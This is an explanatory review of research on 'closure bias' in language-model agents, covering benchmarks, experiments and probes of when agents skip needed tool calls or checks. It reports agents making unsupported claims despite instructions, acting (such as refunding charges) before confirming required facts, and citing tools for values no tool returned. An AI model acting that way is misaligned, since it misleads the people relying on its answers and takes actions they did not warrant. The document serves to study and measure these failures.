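The main uncertainty is how many needless checks such a controller would make in ordinary work. Bronder included 32 tables with no missing values and gave the model redundant evidence on 30 of them, to see whether it would change a correct answer. Every answer on the 32 tables was correct and stayed correct. This shows that the extra evidence was harmless, but not that the controller would avoid unnecessary checks. On these tables, the controller always has correct information about whether evidence is missing, which no program has for everyday documents.

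### Does this show closure bias?

The 33 claims meet the four conditions for a closure event unless the query had some hidden drawback. Showing a bias also requires comparing them with unnecessary queries.

In the 96-case automatic-check experiment, Qwen made an unsupported claim in 33% of the cases that needed a query. It made an unnecessary query on only 2 of the 32 complete tables (6%). By this rough comparison, Qwen was more likely to stop too early than to query needlessly. However, the experiment was small and had an unusually high failure rate. The main experiment cannot confirm the pattern because it contained no complete tables.

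Other agents show the opposite tendency. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) used a related method, copying an agent's history at some point and making the copy answer at once. The agents rarely stopped querying, even when their own reports favoured answering.

On 29 of the 31 failing tables, the model made an unsupported claim with only one of the two seeds. These failures could be meaningless slips, but a small, uniform tendency would produce the same pattern. If every run on every table had a 6.4% chance of failing, about 31 tables would fail once and one would fail twice, which is close to the observed 29 and 2. So the failures don't seem to come from a few tables that confuse the model, and two runs are too few to tell much about any one table.

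Similar instability appears in more realistic tasks. *CAVEAT* (2026), a study of computer-using agents, includes shopping tasks in which the shop's interests conflict with the customer's. It describes 23 runs in which the agent found the best product and then rejected it because it misread, forgot or misjudged a fact, often by confusing the list price with the price the customer would pay. These runs came from 19 settings, and in 13 of those settings the agent succeeded on another attempt.

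With other gaps, a model can make the same error every time. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026) removed a person's tax residency from their profile, and Gemini 3.1 Pro filled in "resident" in all 15 runs in which it read the profile. These are not closure events, because no query could have supplied the missing fact.

Poor instructions probably don't explain Qwen's claims. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), two models answered questions that their reference material only partly covered. Without an instruction to stay within the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. Adding that instruction, in one sentence, reduced the rates to zero and 6%. Bronder's prompt already forbade assumptions, so the 6% in his experiment occurred despite a similar instruction.

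Bronder did not test the most important predictions. He did not vary the stakes or the resources a query used, so his results cannot distinguish a general reluctance to check from overconfidence or a wrongly learned estimate of those resources. He also did not vary how finished the available answer looked.

*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) comes closer to testing the effect of a finished-looking answer, although without tools. Madiraju added to school mathematics problems a statement that the original problem did not support. Some statements were useless for the calculation, such as "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", and others supplied a number, such as "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3". When asked for the total in dollars, one model replied in the Ohio version that the problem contained no financial information, but in the $3 version it multiplied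 14 by $3 and answered $42.

Across four models with up to 26 billion parameters, the usable statements reduced the share of responses that flagged a problem by 8 to 30 percentage points and raised the share that gave an answer by 9 to 37 points. So whether a model flags a gap depends partly on whether it has material to fill it with, even if that material is no better supported. Lucas's three visible YES values in Bronder's tables may have served as such material.

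Madiraju points out that a cooperative listener who hears "given that Jones sells each of them for $3" works out the answer on that assumption. He never told the models to reject facts that appeared only in the question, so answering $42 was not clearly a mistake. Bronder's prompt did forbid such assumptions, but it gave the model no value for Emma. An experiment that forbids such assumptions and also supplies a value in the question would be more informative.

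Bronder's study also needs independent confirmation. It is a preprint by one unaffiliated researcher, who discloses that AI systems helped check the evidence and that one of them drafted the manuscript. He fixed his schedules and scoring rules before collecting the main results, and his script can recompute the counts from the raw records. But those records are in a private repository, so outsiders cannot yet run that check. No independent replication appears to exist as of October 2026. Bronder has drafted two follow-ups, one with Google's recommended settings for Gemma and one with a newer Qwen model, but the August preprint contains no results from either.

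### Pushing agents to commit and holding them back

Two experiments that Bronder cites change an agent's commitment directly. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, tried to increase it. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on 100 questions from HotpotQA, a set in which many questions require facts from several documents. The agent could search, retrieve documents and finish. At the third step, the researchers added one of two messages or none, running each condition ten times per question.

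One message told the agent to commit to a reasoning strategy based on the evidence it had, and not to "change strategies or start over". The other, a filler message of about the same length, told the agent to continue as normal and work at its own pace. Comparing the two separates the effect of the instruction from the effect of adding text.

The researchers measured how much the number of steps varied between runs of the same question, as the standard deviation divided by the mean:

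| | No message | Filler | Commitment message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in number of steps | 0.112 | 0.132 | 0.095 |
| Accuracy | 0.923 | 0.902 | 0.908 |

The commitment message reduced variation by 28% compared with the filler message, which told the agent to take its time. Compared with no message, it reduced variation by 15%, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Part of the 28% may therefore come from the filler, which seemed to increase variation, although that effect was not significant either.

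The difference in accuracy between the two messages was also too small to be significant. Of the 89 questions that the agent consistently got right without a message, it still consistently got 88 right with the commitment message. All four that it had consistently got wrong stayed wrong.

Bronder describes this experiment as creating premature commitment. Mehta and Datta are more cautious. They call commitment premature only when the agent settles before it gathers or uses evidence that would have changed its path, and they say they did not observe this directly. They also compared the model's internal states between runs, but similar states showed that its behaviour had stabilised, not that its answer was right. The experiment shows that a sentence can make an agent's path more uniform, but not that it makes the agent stop too soon. Testing for closure bias would require measuring whether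 the committed agents skipped searches that would have improved their answers.

*Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ECLoop, a system that does the reverse and holds agents back. ECLoop sits between a coding agent and the program it is repairing. The agent can read and search freely, but ECLoop controls when it may edit code or submit a repair.

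Before the work starts, a language model reads the bug report and lists what the agent should examine before each kind of action. A condition might require the agent to read every function that calls the one it wants to change. ECLoop links these conditions to places in the code and drops any that it cannot check. It then tracks the agent's commands and marks off conditions as the agent meets them. If the agent tries to edit too early, ECLoop holds the edit and lists the unmet conditions. After three holds for the same target, it allows the edit and records that conditions were unmet.

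The researchers tested ECLoop on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with hidden tests:

| Agent software and model | Solved without ECLoop | Solved with ECLoop | Change in tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent, GPT-5-mini | 56.2% | 68.0% | −12.1% |
| mini-swe-agent, MiniMax-M2.5 | 75.8% | 80.6% | −6.2% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5-mini | 40.4% | 50.8% | −5.4% |
| Codex CLI, MiniMax-M2.5 | 74.8% | 79.8% | −1.4% |

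Tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, largely determine its cost. Since the agents solved more tasks with fewer tokens, their early edits did not save effort overall. This is hard to reconcile with a well-judged trade-off, although an agent might still have saved effort at the moment of the edit and spent more later.

Xu and colleagues also had the models review and revise their own repairs up to three times without new evidence. The share of solved tasks fell slightly, by 1.4 and 1.8 percentage points. Similarly, another turn changed nothing in Bronder's uninformative replays.

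ECLoop both delays the agent and tells it where to look, so better guidance could explain some of the gain. To test this, Xu and colleagues removed parts of the system on 100 tasks with GPT-5-mini. The full version solved 68 tasks, compared with 58 without the holds and 63 without the guidance. The holds therefore seem to matter, but each version was run only once, and the smaller difference could easily be chance. The researchers also scored only whether the final repair passed the tests, not how often the original agents had edited code when the evidence left the question open.

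### A later test with current models

The closest later experiment concerns actions instead of answers. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) built 656 cases in areas such as customer service, law and healthcare. In one, an agent must confirm that a charge is a duplicate and qualifies for a refund before refunding it. As with Bronder's controller, a correct outcome is not enough, so a program checks the record of tool calls to see whether the agent established each required fact before it acted.

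The researchers tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and three other models, each with two kinds of agent software. In cases that called for a single action, when the agents acted, they did so before the evidence was complete 37% to 67% of the time. When they had all the evidence, nine of the ten combinations of model and software completed the action correctly at least 93% of the time. The agents were much better at using evidence than at getting it, as Bronder also found with Qwen.

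The rates are not comparable with Bronder's 6%, because his prompt named the missing value and its location, whereas these agents had to work out which facts they needed. Some of their failures may have occurred because poor planning left the agent unaware that it needed a record, not because it chose to skip the check.

The researchers then made one decisive record unavailable in each of 43 cases and tested three of the models again. The agents still acted in 47% to 53% of the runs. In 65 of the 66 runs with an action, the agent called the tool that should have returned the record, but the count does not show whether the agent saw that the record was missing before it acted.

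Lin and colleagues also varied the instructions. Telling the agent that the task was urgent had no clear effect, and neither did warning it that missing evidence does not mean an action is safe. But when the person making the request said that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory, the number of runs with an action fell from 23 to 6, from 20 to 10, and from 23 to 6 out of 43. If agents finished sooner whenever the context made a question look settled, this claim should have increased those numbers. It may instead have drawn attention to the missing record, but the experiment did not test why the agents held back.

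## Benchmarks that count skipped and unnecessary tool calls

Benchmarks run many models on the same tasks, so they can show whether skipped calls are common or specific to a model like Bronder's Qwen. But most report only the share of correct final answers, which doesn't show how the agent failed.

Suppose three support agents each give the wrong answer to 20 out of 100 refund questions. The first never opened the ledger for those 20. The second opened it and misread the entries. The third opens the ledger for everything, even questions about opening hours, and ignores some of what it finds. All three score 80%, but only the first might have closure bias. A benchmark for closure bias therefore needs some tasks that require a tool call, some that don't, and a record of what the agent did on both.

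### ToolFailBench

In *ToolFailBench*, Soni (2026) compared 19 models on 1,000 tasks from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needs a specific value, such as a share price, and has a tool that returns it. The tools are fake and return values that Soni chose to contradict what a model would probably remember. For example, if the model remembers a price of about $180, the tool might return $247.83, so an answer of $180 shows that the model did not use the tool's result.

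The other 250 tasks are controls, which come with the same tools but require general knowledge, such as what a financial concept means. Under the finance instructions, for example, the model must call a tool for any specific value rather than "answer from memory", and must answer conceptual questions directly.

Soni distinguishes four failures in the use of tools:

- **Tool skip:** the task needs a tool, but the model makes no valid call.
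- **Ignored result:** the model calls the tool but does not use what it returns.
- **Invented output:** the model calls the tool but adds details that the tool did not return.
- **Unnecessary call:** the model calls a tool on a control task.

A program labels each response by fixed rules, two language models label it separately, and the majority decides. The responses are short, which makes this easier than judging the records of long tasks. These are the results for five of the models:

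| Model | Tool skip | Ignored result | Invented output | Unnecessary call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 11.80% | 1.74% | 0.13% | 0.81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.64% | 4.41% | 0.67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.53% | 5.11% | 1.08% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.23% | 11.17% | 2.02% | 77.73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.64% | 30.43% | 1.61% | 98.39% |

The first three columns are shares of the tasks that need a tool, and the last is a share of the controls. Seventeen of the 19 models skipped between 11.80% and 28.53% of the calls they needed, but made unnecessary calls on at most 1.61% of the controls. At face value, this imbalance is what closure bias predicts.

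Llama-3.1-8B skipped fewer needed calls than Qwen2.5-7B, but it also called a tool on nearly every control. A benchmark without controls would therefore have ranked it as better at deciding when to call a tool. Model size does not explain the difference in unnecessary calls, since Qwen2.5-72B made none and the similarly large Llama-3.1-70B made them on more than three quarters of the controls.

### Why a skip rate is an upper bound

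Several kinds of response that ToolFailBench counts as skips are not closure events. One is a malformed call, such as a call written as ordinary text inside the answer. The software doesn't run it, so Soni counts a skip, even though the model may have been trying to check. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025), a study of search agents, avoids this by counting "No Search" separately from invalid searches, such as a blank query.

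A refusal to answer also counts as a skip. It may be unhelpful, but it does not meet condition 4 because the agent has not stated anything as settled.

Both model judges are instructed to record a skip if the tested model did not call the expected tool, even if it called another one. On the controls, any call counts as unnecessary. This asymmetry makes models look more reluctant to call tools than they are. It may also help explain why Llama-3.1-8B apparently called tools more often on the controls than on the tasks that needed them.

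The published rates do not separate these cases from confident answers given without a check, so the skip rate is only an upper limit on the rate of closure events. It is an upper limit only because one call is enough to settle each task. On longer tasks, an agent can make one call and still stop too early, as in the forty-page contract example.

The remaining skips could also come from overconfidence. Soni uses fake values, so every remembered value is wrong, but a model has no way to detect this. In ordinary work, its memory of a statute would often be correct. The instruction not to rely on memory makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because models sometimes fail to follow instructions.

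Soni left two other models, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, out of the main comparison because neither made a single clean call on the tasks that needed one. Several of their answers gave plausible values and named a tool as the source, though no tool had returned those values. For mistral-7b, the software that reads the model's calls may have caused part of the problem.

### Separating reluctance from poor judgement

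A model can skip calls because it can't tell which tasks need them, or because it calls only when the signs of need are strong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates these two causes. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models.

The theory uses two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of tasks needing a call on which the model makes one, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of other tasks on which it also makes one. They give two measures:

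d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The sensitivity, d′, measures how well the model tells the two kinds of task apart, and a value of zero means it can't. The criterion, c, is how strong the apparent need for a tool must be before the model calls one. A positive c means the model is biased against calling, and a negative c means it is biased toward it.

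Dong and colleagues give an example from When2Call, an existing benchmark. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini have almost the same accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, when tasks that need the tool and tasks that don't count equally. But Gemma rarely calls the tool, even when it should, while Phi calls it on most tasks, including many where it shouldn't.

Soni does not report d′ or c, but the formulas give them from the published rates:

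| | Grok-4.3 | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| H (100% minus the skip rate) | 0.882 | 0.758 |
| F (the unnecessary-call rate) | 0.008 | 0.777 |
| z(H) | 1.19 | 0.70 |
| z(F) | −2.40 | 0.76 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | about 3.6 | about 0 |
| Criterion, c | about +0.6 | about −0.7 |

The skip rates of Grok-4.3 (12%) and Llama-3.1-70B (24%) don't show that the two models skip tool calls for different reasons. Grok is very good at distinguishing tasks that need a call from tasks that don't, but it has a bias against calling. Llama calls tools readily but does not distinguish the two kinds of task at all.

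The best criterion depends on how many tasks need a call and how bad each kind of error is. In this benchmark, three quarters of the tasks need a call. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best criterion for a model with Grok's sensitivity is ln(1/3)/3.6, or about −0.3. The model would then skip about 2% of the needed calls and make unnecessary ones on about 7% of the controls, for a total of roughly 30 errors instead of 90. The model could not have known the proportion of tasks that need a call, but if it had assumed half, the best criterion would still have been zero, not +0.6.

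This calculation depends on three assumptions:

1. The apparent need for a call follows a normal curve with the same spread for both kinds of task.
2. The model uses one fixed threshold for all five subjects.
3. The labels are right, although some skips are really malformed calls, refusals or calls to another tool.

The third assumption is doubtful, but it probably doesn't change the direction of Grok's result. The formula makes c positive whenever the skip rate exceeds the unnecessary-call rate, so more than nine tenths of Grok's skips would have to be mislabelled for c to fall to zero.

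The size of c is much less certain. Grok's false-alarm rate comes from only about two controls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-7B had no false alarms, so z is infinite for their false-alarm rates. A common correction is to count half a false alarm for each, which gives c values of about +0.9 and +1.2, but another correction would give different values.

The controls may also be too easy. A request for an explanation is obviously different from a request for today's share price, and the finance instructions even list typical phrases. Easier controls produce fewer false alarms, which raises both d′ and c without any change in the model. Dong and colleagues warn that when examples are labelled only "call" or "don't call", the criterion depends on the benchmark's mix of examples and cannot be compared with one from another benchmark.

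The FLIPACT test uses a rule to compute how much an action would help. For instance, a humidifier helps a very dry room and harms a dangerously wet one, and the model has to say whether using it is wise. Of the 21 models whose threshold for saying yes the researchers could determine well, 18 said yes less often than the rule warranted. When the researchers reversed the wording for 16 models, so that "no" meant "act", 12 remained reluctant to act. A preference for the word "no" explained the reluctance of the other four.

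This seems to support a general reluctance to act, but a model's criterion on FLIPACT did not consistently predict its criterion on other benchmarks. Two releases of Mistral Small with the same number of parameters had criteria with opposite signs. A model can also refuse to use a humidifier without claiming to know anything, so the test measures readiness to act, not a tendency to give finished answers.

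### When the tool and the model's memory disagree

Skipping a tool can be sensible if the model's memory is more reliable. Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, asked seven models the same questions twice, once with instructions to use only memory and once with instructions to use only tools. The questions came from standard tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The researchers counted a conflict whenever the two answers differed:

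| Model | All conflicts | Only the tool answer was right | Only the memory answer was right | Both were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.1% | 7.2% | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 15.5% | 9.1% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 75.4% | 5.6% | 33.4% | 36.4% |

For GPT-4o, the tool corrected memory more often than it misled the model. QwQ would have done much better answering from memory, so its skipped calls on such questions would not be evidence of bias. In the checking rule's terms, its q was lower than its p. The paper's text gives an average conflict rate of 49.8%, but the seven rates in its table average about 40%. The researchers also relied on prompts to restrict the models to one source, so errors in the tool answers may come from clumsy tool use as much as from bad tools.

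In ToolFailBench the tool is always right, and most models accepted its results. All but the two Llama models ignored the result on at most 5.48% of the tasks that needed a tool. The instructions called the tool's result "ground truth", which encouraged models to accept it. Models ignored results most often in finance, where the median rate was 12.24% by the program's labels, compared with 0.68% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that remembered share prices and similar figures may compete with the tool's values, but doesn't treat this as established.

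All 17 of these models skipped the tool more often than they ignored its result. Bronder and Lin and colleagues also found that models were weaker at getting evidence than at using it.

### Searching too much

Other studies report that models search too much. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions. Half of the questions had no proper answer, so the model should abstain. Some of these were about the unknown future, some had a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and others left out a necessary detail ("What is the capital of Georgia?").

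With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while the share of unanswerable questions on which the models abstained fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Most of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes 3 (3B), which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models lost about 2.5 percentage points on average, and one of them, Kimi K2, improved slightly. The nine models' individual abstention rates without search average 53.6%, though the published average is 54.7%.

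Xie and colleagues then estimated how many searches were unnecessary. For questions that six of the models had answered correctly, they removed the searches one at a time, starting with the last, and had the model answer using only those that remained. The models had averaged 0.620 searches per question, when 0.364 would have been enough. That is 70% more than necessary, which is hard to reconcile with a general reluctance to use tools.

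However, this method can only detect unnecessary tool calls, because it leaves out every question the model got wrong, including those where it searched too little. It also relies on hindsight. If the support agent queries the ledger and finds that the email was right, the query counts as unnecessary, even though the chance of an error made it worth running.

The fall in abstention concerns the other half of a closure event, the unsupported claim. The models did search, but then gave a settled answer to a question that had none. They abstained at least 89% of the time when the documents they found indicated only that there was no answer, but at most 20% of the time when the documents contained only material that seemed to support one. Madiraju's experiment with unsupported prices showed a similar effect.

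Excess and reluctance can occur in the same model. In *Search Wisely*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined the individual steps of two search agents built on the same 7-billion-parameter model:

| Agent | Searches for something it could have answered itself | Steps without a search that contained an error |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Searcher | 20.2% | 63% |
| Search-R1 | 27.7% | 34.0% |

The first column is a share of the steps with a search and the second is a share of the steps without one, so the larger figures in the second don't show that the agents lean towards searching too little. Some of the errors may also come from faulty reasoning that no search would have fixed.

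Poor judgement alone can cause both skipped and unnecessary calls. By the formulas above, a model with a sensitivity of 1 and a criterion of zero, meaning no bias for or against calling, would skip 31% of the calls it needs and make unnecessary ones on 31% of the other tasks. The same researchers trained a smaller agent to search only when it was confident that a search was appropriate. Unnecessary searches fell from 21.1% to 19.9%, and errors in steps without a search fell from 42.0% to 34.7%. If training had only made the agent more likely to search, unnecessary searches should have risen.

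An agent might also be reluctant to start searching but slow to stop. ToolFailBench tests only whether the model makes a first call, whereas Xie and colleagues count all the searches on a question. *SAAS* (2026), which trained a search agent with rewards for correct final answers, found that the agent searched when it already knew enough and kept searching after it no longer needed to. Anyone making a claim about closure bias therefore has to specify whether it concerns the decision to start searching or the decision to stop.

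### Noticing that a source is incomplete

An agent has no reason to make a resolving call if it thinks its source already settles the question. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu et al., 2026) tests whether models can distinguish sources that settle a question from sources that don't. One example asks whether any paper at a conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title, and shows a list of titles without that phrase. If the list is the conference's full index, the answer is no. If it contains only the top 20 search results, or only main-track papers, the answer is unknown.

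The main test had 2,500 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair had the same question and the same facts, but only one had a source that covered everything the question asked about. The researchers call a wrong "no" over-closure and a needless "unknown" under-closure. Without an explanation of the rule, all three models leaned towards over-closure:

| Model | Over-closure | Under-closure |
|---|---|---|
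| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.2% | 21.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8% | 11.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.0% | 0.9% |

The models did worst when only the type of source implied that a list was partial. Across four of the prompts, they answered 0% to 28% of these cases correctly, compared with 82% to 100% of the matching cases with a complete source. Telling them to prefer "unknown" mostly replaced one kind of error with the other. For example, when Qwen already had the rule, adding this instruction reduced its over-closure from 26.9% to 13.0% but increased its under-closure from 13.2% to 30.6%.

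Min and colleagues also made the models write down what the question covered, what the evidence covered and whether the evidence was sufficient. In 45% to 72% of wrong responses, depending on the model, the first mistake was in the description of the evidence. For example, a model that describes the top 20 results as a complete index has missed that the evidence covers less than the question.

In other wrong responses, both descriptions were adequate and only the final judgement was wrong. These made up 25.5% of Qwen's errors, 30.7% of Claude's and 1.3% of Gemma's. In some, the model may have identified the gap and answered anyway, but others were needless "unknown" answers. The model wrote both descriptions and the judgement in one response, so the descriptions may not show how it reached the judgement.

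*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) states in the prompt which kinds of record are complete, so the model doesn't have to detect the gap itself. In one scenario, a program can go live only if it has passed its tests and been approved, but the record doesn't mention approval. If the record of approvals is complete, the program has not been approved and cannot go live. If it is incomplete, the answer is unknown.

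The researchers tested each of 320 scenarios under three rules: no record is complete, every record is complete, or only listed records are complete. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 93.6% of the 960 cases correctly, but it got all three versions right in only 77.4% of the scenarios where the answer depended on the rule. A model that always applied the same rule would score at least 70% overall but get none of these scenarios fully right, so overall accuracy hides this failure too.

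Many of the errors were the opposite of closure bias. When only the listed records were complete, DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5 correctly answered "unknown" in every case that depended on an unlisted record. They were right in only 50% to 62% of the cases that depended on a listed record, often answering "unknown" when the record settled the question. When they had to choose an action, they asked for more information in 21% to 23% of the cases where they should have refused the request. However, DeepSeek V4 Flash treated an incomplete source as complete in 30% of the relevant cases when the evidence came from two sources.

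Together, the two benchmarks suggest that models overclaim more when they have to infer that a source is incomplete than when the prompt includes that information. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ. But if the pattern holds, some apparent closure bias is a failure to notice that the source is incomplete, and telling the agent that its list is partial should help.

That would not help an agent that says what information is missing and answers anyway. Bronder's Qwen, for example, still made some unsupported claims even though the prompt named the missing value. Neither benchmark gives the model a working tool to look up the missing information, so they can't show whether a model that notices a gap would fill it.

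## What a model's internal states show about the decision to call

When an agent answers without checking, its internal state may contain no sign that a tool was needed, or a sign that had no effect on the reply. The transcript looks the same in both cases. Researchers who run an open model on their own machines can record the numbers it computes before it replies, and several teams have searched them for such a sign.

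### How a linear probe works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations or a hidden state. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, has 80 layers and uses 8,192 numbers per token at each one. The state at the prompt's last token is especially important here because the model uses it to choose the first token of its reply, which may start a tool call.

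A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and turns the total into a probability:

P(tool needed) = σ(w · h + k)

Here h is the hidden state, w the list of weights, k the constant, and σ a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose a state had only two numbers, 2 and 1, with weights of 1.5 and −1 and a constant of −1. The total would be 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, which σ turns into a probability of 0.73. Researchers train the probe on tasks with known labels, such as "needed the tool" and "did not", adjusting the probe's weights but not the model until the probabilities fit the labels. They then test the probe on other tasks.

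If the probe succeeds, the hidden state contains information about the label that a weighted sum can extract, but the model may not use it. For example, a probe trained on a support agent's conversations might learn that messages about money usually need a ledger query. The agent's hidden state would reveal that a message is about money because the model has processed the words, even if nothing in the model connects money with a need to check. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) also warns against inferring use from a probe's accuracy.

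The last token's state also contains more than the user's request. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), researchers kept a request fixed but deleted the tool it called for. They then predicted which other tool the model would name, once from the state before the deletion and once from the state after it. At the last layer, exactly one of the two predictions was right in 21 comparisons, and in 18 of those it was the one from the state after the deletion. A probe at that position may respond to the tools on offer as well as to the request.

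Changing the activations is a stronger test. In steering, researchers add a multiple of w to the hidden state and see whether the model behaves differently. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) uses steering to suppress or inject the activations associated with a decision to call a tool, then examines how the model's written reasoning changes.

### Which calls a given model needs

Most benchmarks label a task as needing a tool or not, regardless of which model attempts it. But a small model may need a calculator for a multiplication that a larger one gets right every time. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the need separately for each model. It counts a tool as necessary for a question if the model fails at least once in ten attempts without tools.

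The researchers then offered the tool and recorded whether the model called it. They tested four models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models had a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability. Depending on the model, the decision to call the tool did not match the model's need for it in 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions.

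These figures combine skipped and unnecessary calls. The published counts also give the rate of each kind of error:

| Model | Arithmetic: needed calls skipped | Arithmetic: unnecessary calls | TruthfulQA: needed calls skipped | TruthfulQA: unnecessary calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24% | 45% | 68% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70% | 15% | 60% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 14% | 57% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75% | 31% | 74% | 17% |

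The skip rates are shares of the questions for which the model needed the tool, and the rates of unnecessary calls are shares of the questions for which it didn't. For example, Llama-3.2-3B needed the calculator for 2,085 problems and skipped it on 1,559 of them.

Not all of these skips are mistakes under the checking rule. A model that is right nine times out of ten counts as needing the tool, even though a check might not be worthwhile. The label also depends on the number of attempts. With five attempts instead of ten, the average share of arithmetic problems that needed a tool falls from 32.0% to 26.2%, and with fifteen it rises to 34.7%. The definition doesn't consider whether the tool would have helped, which Wu and colleagues measured separately.

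### Whether the errors lean one way

Cheng and colleagues conclude that "no single, uniform bias" can fully explain the errors. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B made 1,526 unnecessary calls and skipped 140 needed ones, but on TruthfulQA it skipped needed calls more often than it made unnecessary ones. Qwen3-4B showed the opposite pattern on both. If the models were generally reluctant to use tools, the more common error should not change with the subject.

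But the counts are misleading when one kind of question is more common. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3-4B skipped 60% of needed calls (153 of 256) and made unnecessary calls on 34% of the other questions (189 of 561). Its unnecessary calls outnumber its skipped ones only because fewer questions needed a call. By rate, seven of the eight combinations of model and task lean towards skipping, and only Qwen3-8B on arithmetic leans towards unnecessary calls. The criterion c from signal detection theory is between about +0.3 and +0.9 in those seven combinations and about −0.3 in the eighth.

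That looks more like evidence of closure bias, but a positive criterion can be sensible when few questions need a tool. Qwen3-8B needed a search for only 215 of the 817 factual questions, and its sensitivity, d′, was only about 0.45. If skipping a needed search were as bad as making an unnecessary one, a model this poor at recognising which questions needed a search should have searched even less. By the usual formulas, its criterion would be right if a skipped search were about twice as bad as an unnecessary one, and it searched too little only if a skip was worse than that. This is plausible when a search is quick, but it depends on the use.

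Poor sensitivity is the clearer result. Across the eight combinations, d′ runs from about −0.2 to 0.8, where zero means calls are unrelated to need. Llama-3.2-3B called the calculator on 31% of the problems it could reliably solve without it and on only 25% of those it could not. Removing any reluctance to call would have increased calls on both kinds of problem without matching them better to need.

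### Recognising a need and acting on it

Cheng and colleagues divide the decision into two stages. In the first, which they call cognition, the model forms an internal representation of whether it needs a tool. In the second, it acts. A model could therefore fail by not recognising the need, or by recognising it and not acting on it. The rest of their diagnosis depends on the assumption that a probe's output measures whether the model recognises the need.

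One probe was trained to predict whether the model needed a tool, and another to predict whether it would call one. Both were tested at every layer and over the last 20 tokens of the question, and scored on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For most models, the need probe scored above 0.4 across broad regions of the middle and late layers on arithmetic, but across much smaller regions on TruthfulQA. The action probe did well on both.

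A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, had the same pattern over its last five tokens:

| Share of positions where the probe scored at least 0.4 | Arithmetic | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Need probe | 86.25% | 39.50% |
| Action probe | 98.75% | 90.25% |

The weights of each probe also define a direction in the space of hidden states. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. At the last layer and last token of the 70B model, where the state determines the reply's first token, the cosine between the need and action directions was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA. The directions were also nearly perpendicular there in the four smaller models, although on arithmetic they were more similar in earlier layers of the two Qwen models.

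If two directions are perpendicular, moving the state along one leaves the other probe's score unchanged. Cheng and colleagues use this to explain why a recognised need often fails to produce a call. But the perpendicular directions may mostly be another description of the mismatch between need and calls. In the four smaller models, calls were only weakly related to need, so we would expect probes trained separately to predict the two to have different directions. Even two randomly chosen directions in a space of 8,192 dimensions are typically nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.01 in magnitude.

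To find which of the two stages the errors arise in, the researchers compared the actual need, the probe's output at the last layer and token, and the model's action on each question for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. On both tasks, by far the most common error was a wrong action on a question where the probe was right. Many of these errors occurred when the probe's output was close to 0 or 1, so they were not confined to borderline cases.

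A further experiment puts a lower limit on the size of this group. The researchers forced a tool call whenever the probe indicated a need and blocked one whenever it did not. The model's action then always matched the probe, so any remaining mismatches were the probe's own errors:

| Model and task | Mismatch before | Mismatch after | Minimum share of the original mismatches where the probe was right |
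|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.58% | 9.42% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.83% | 14.75% | 61% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.49% | 19.92% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.66% | 15.85% | 45% |

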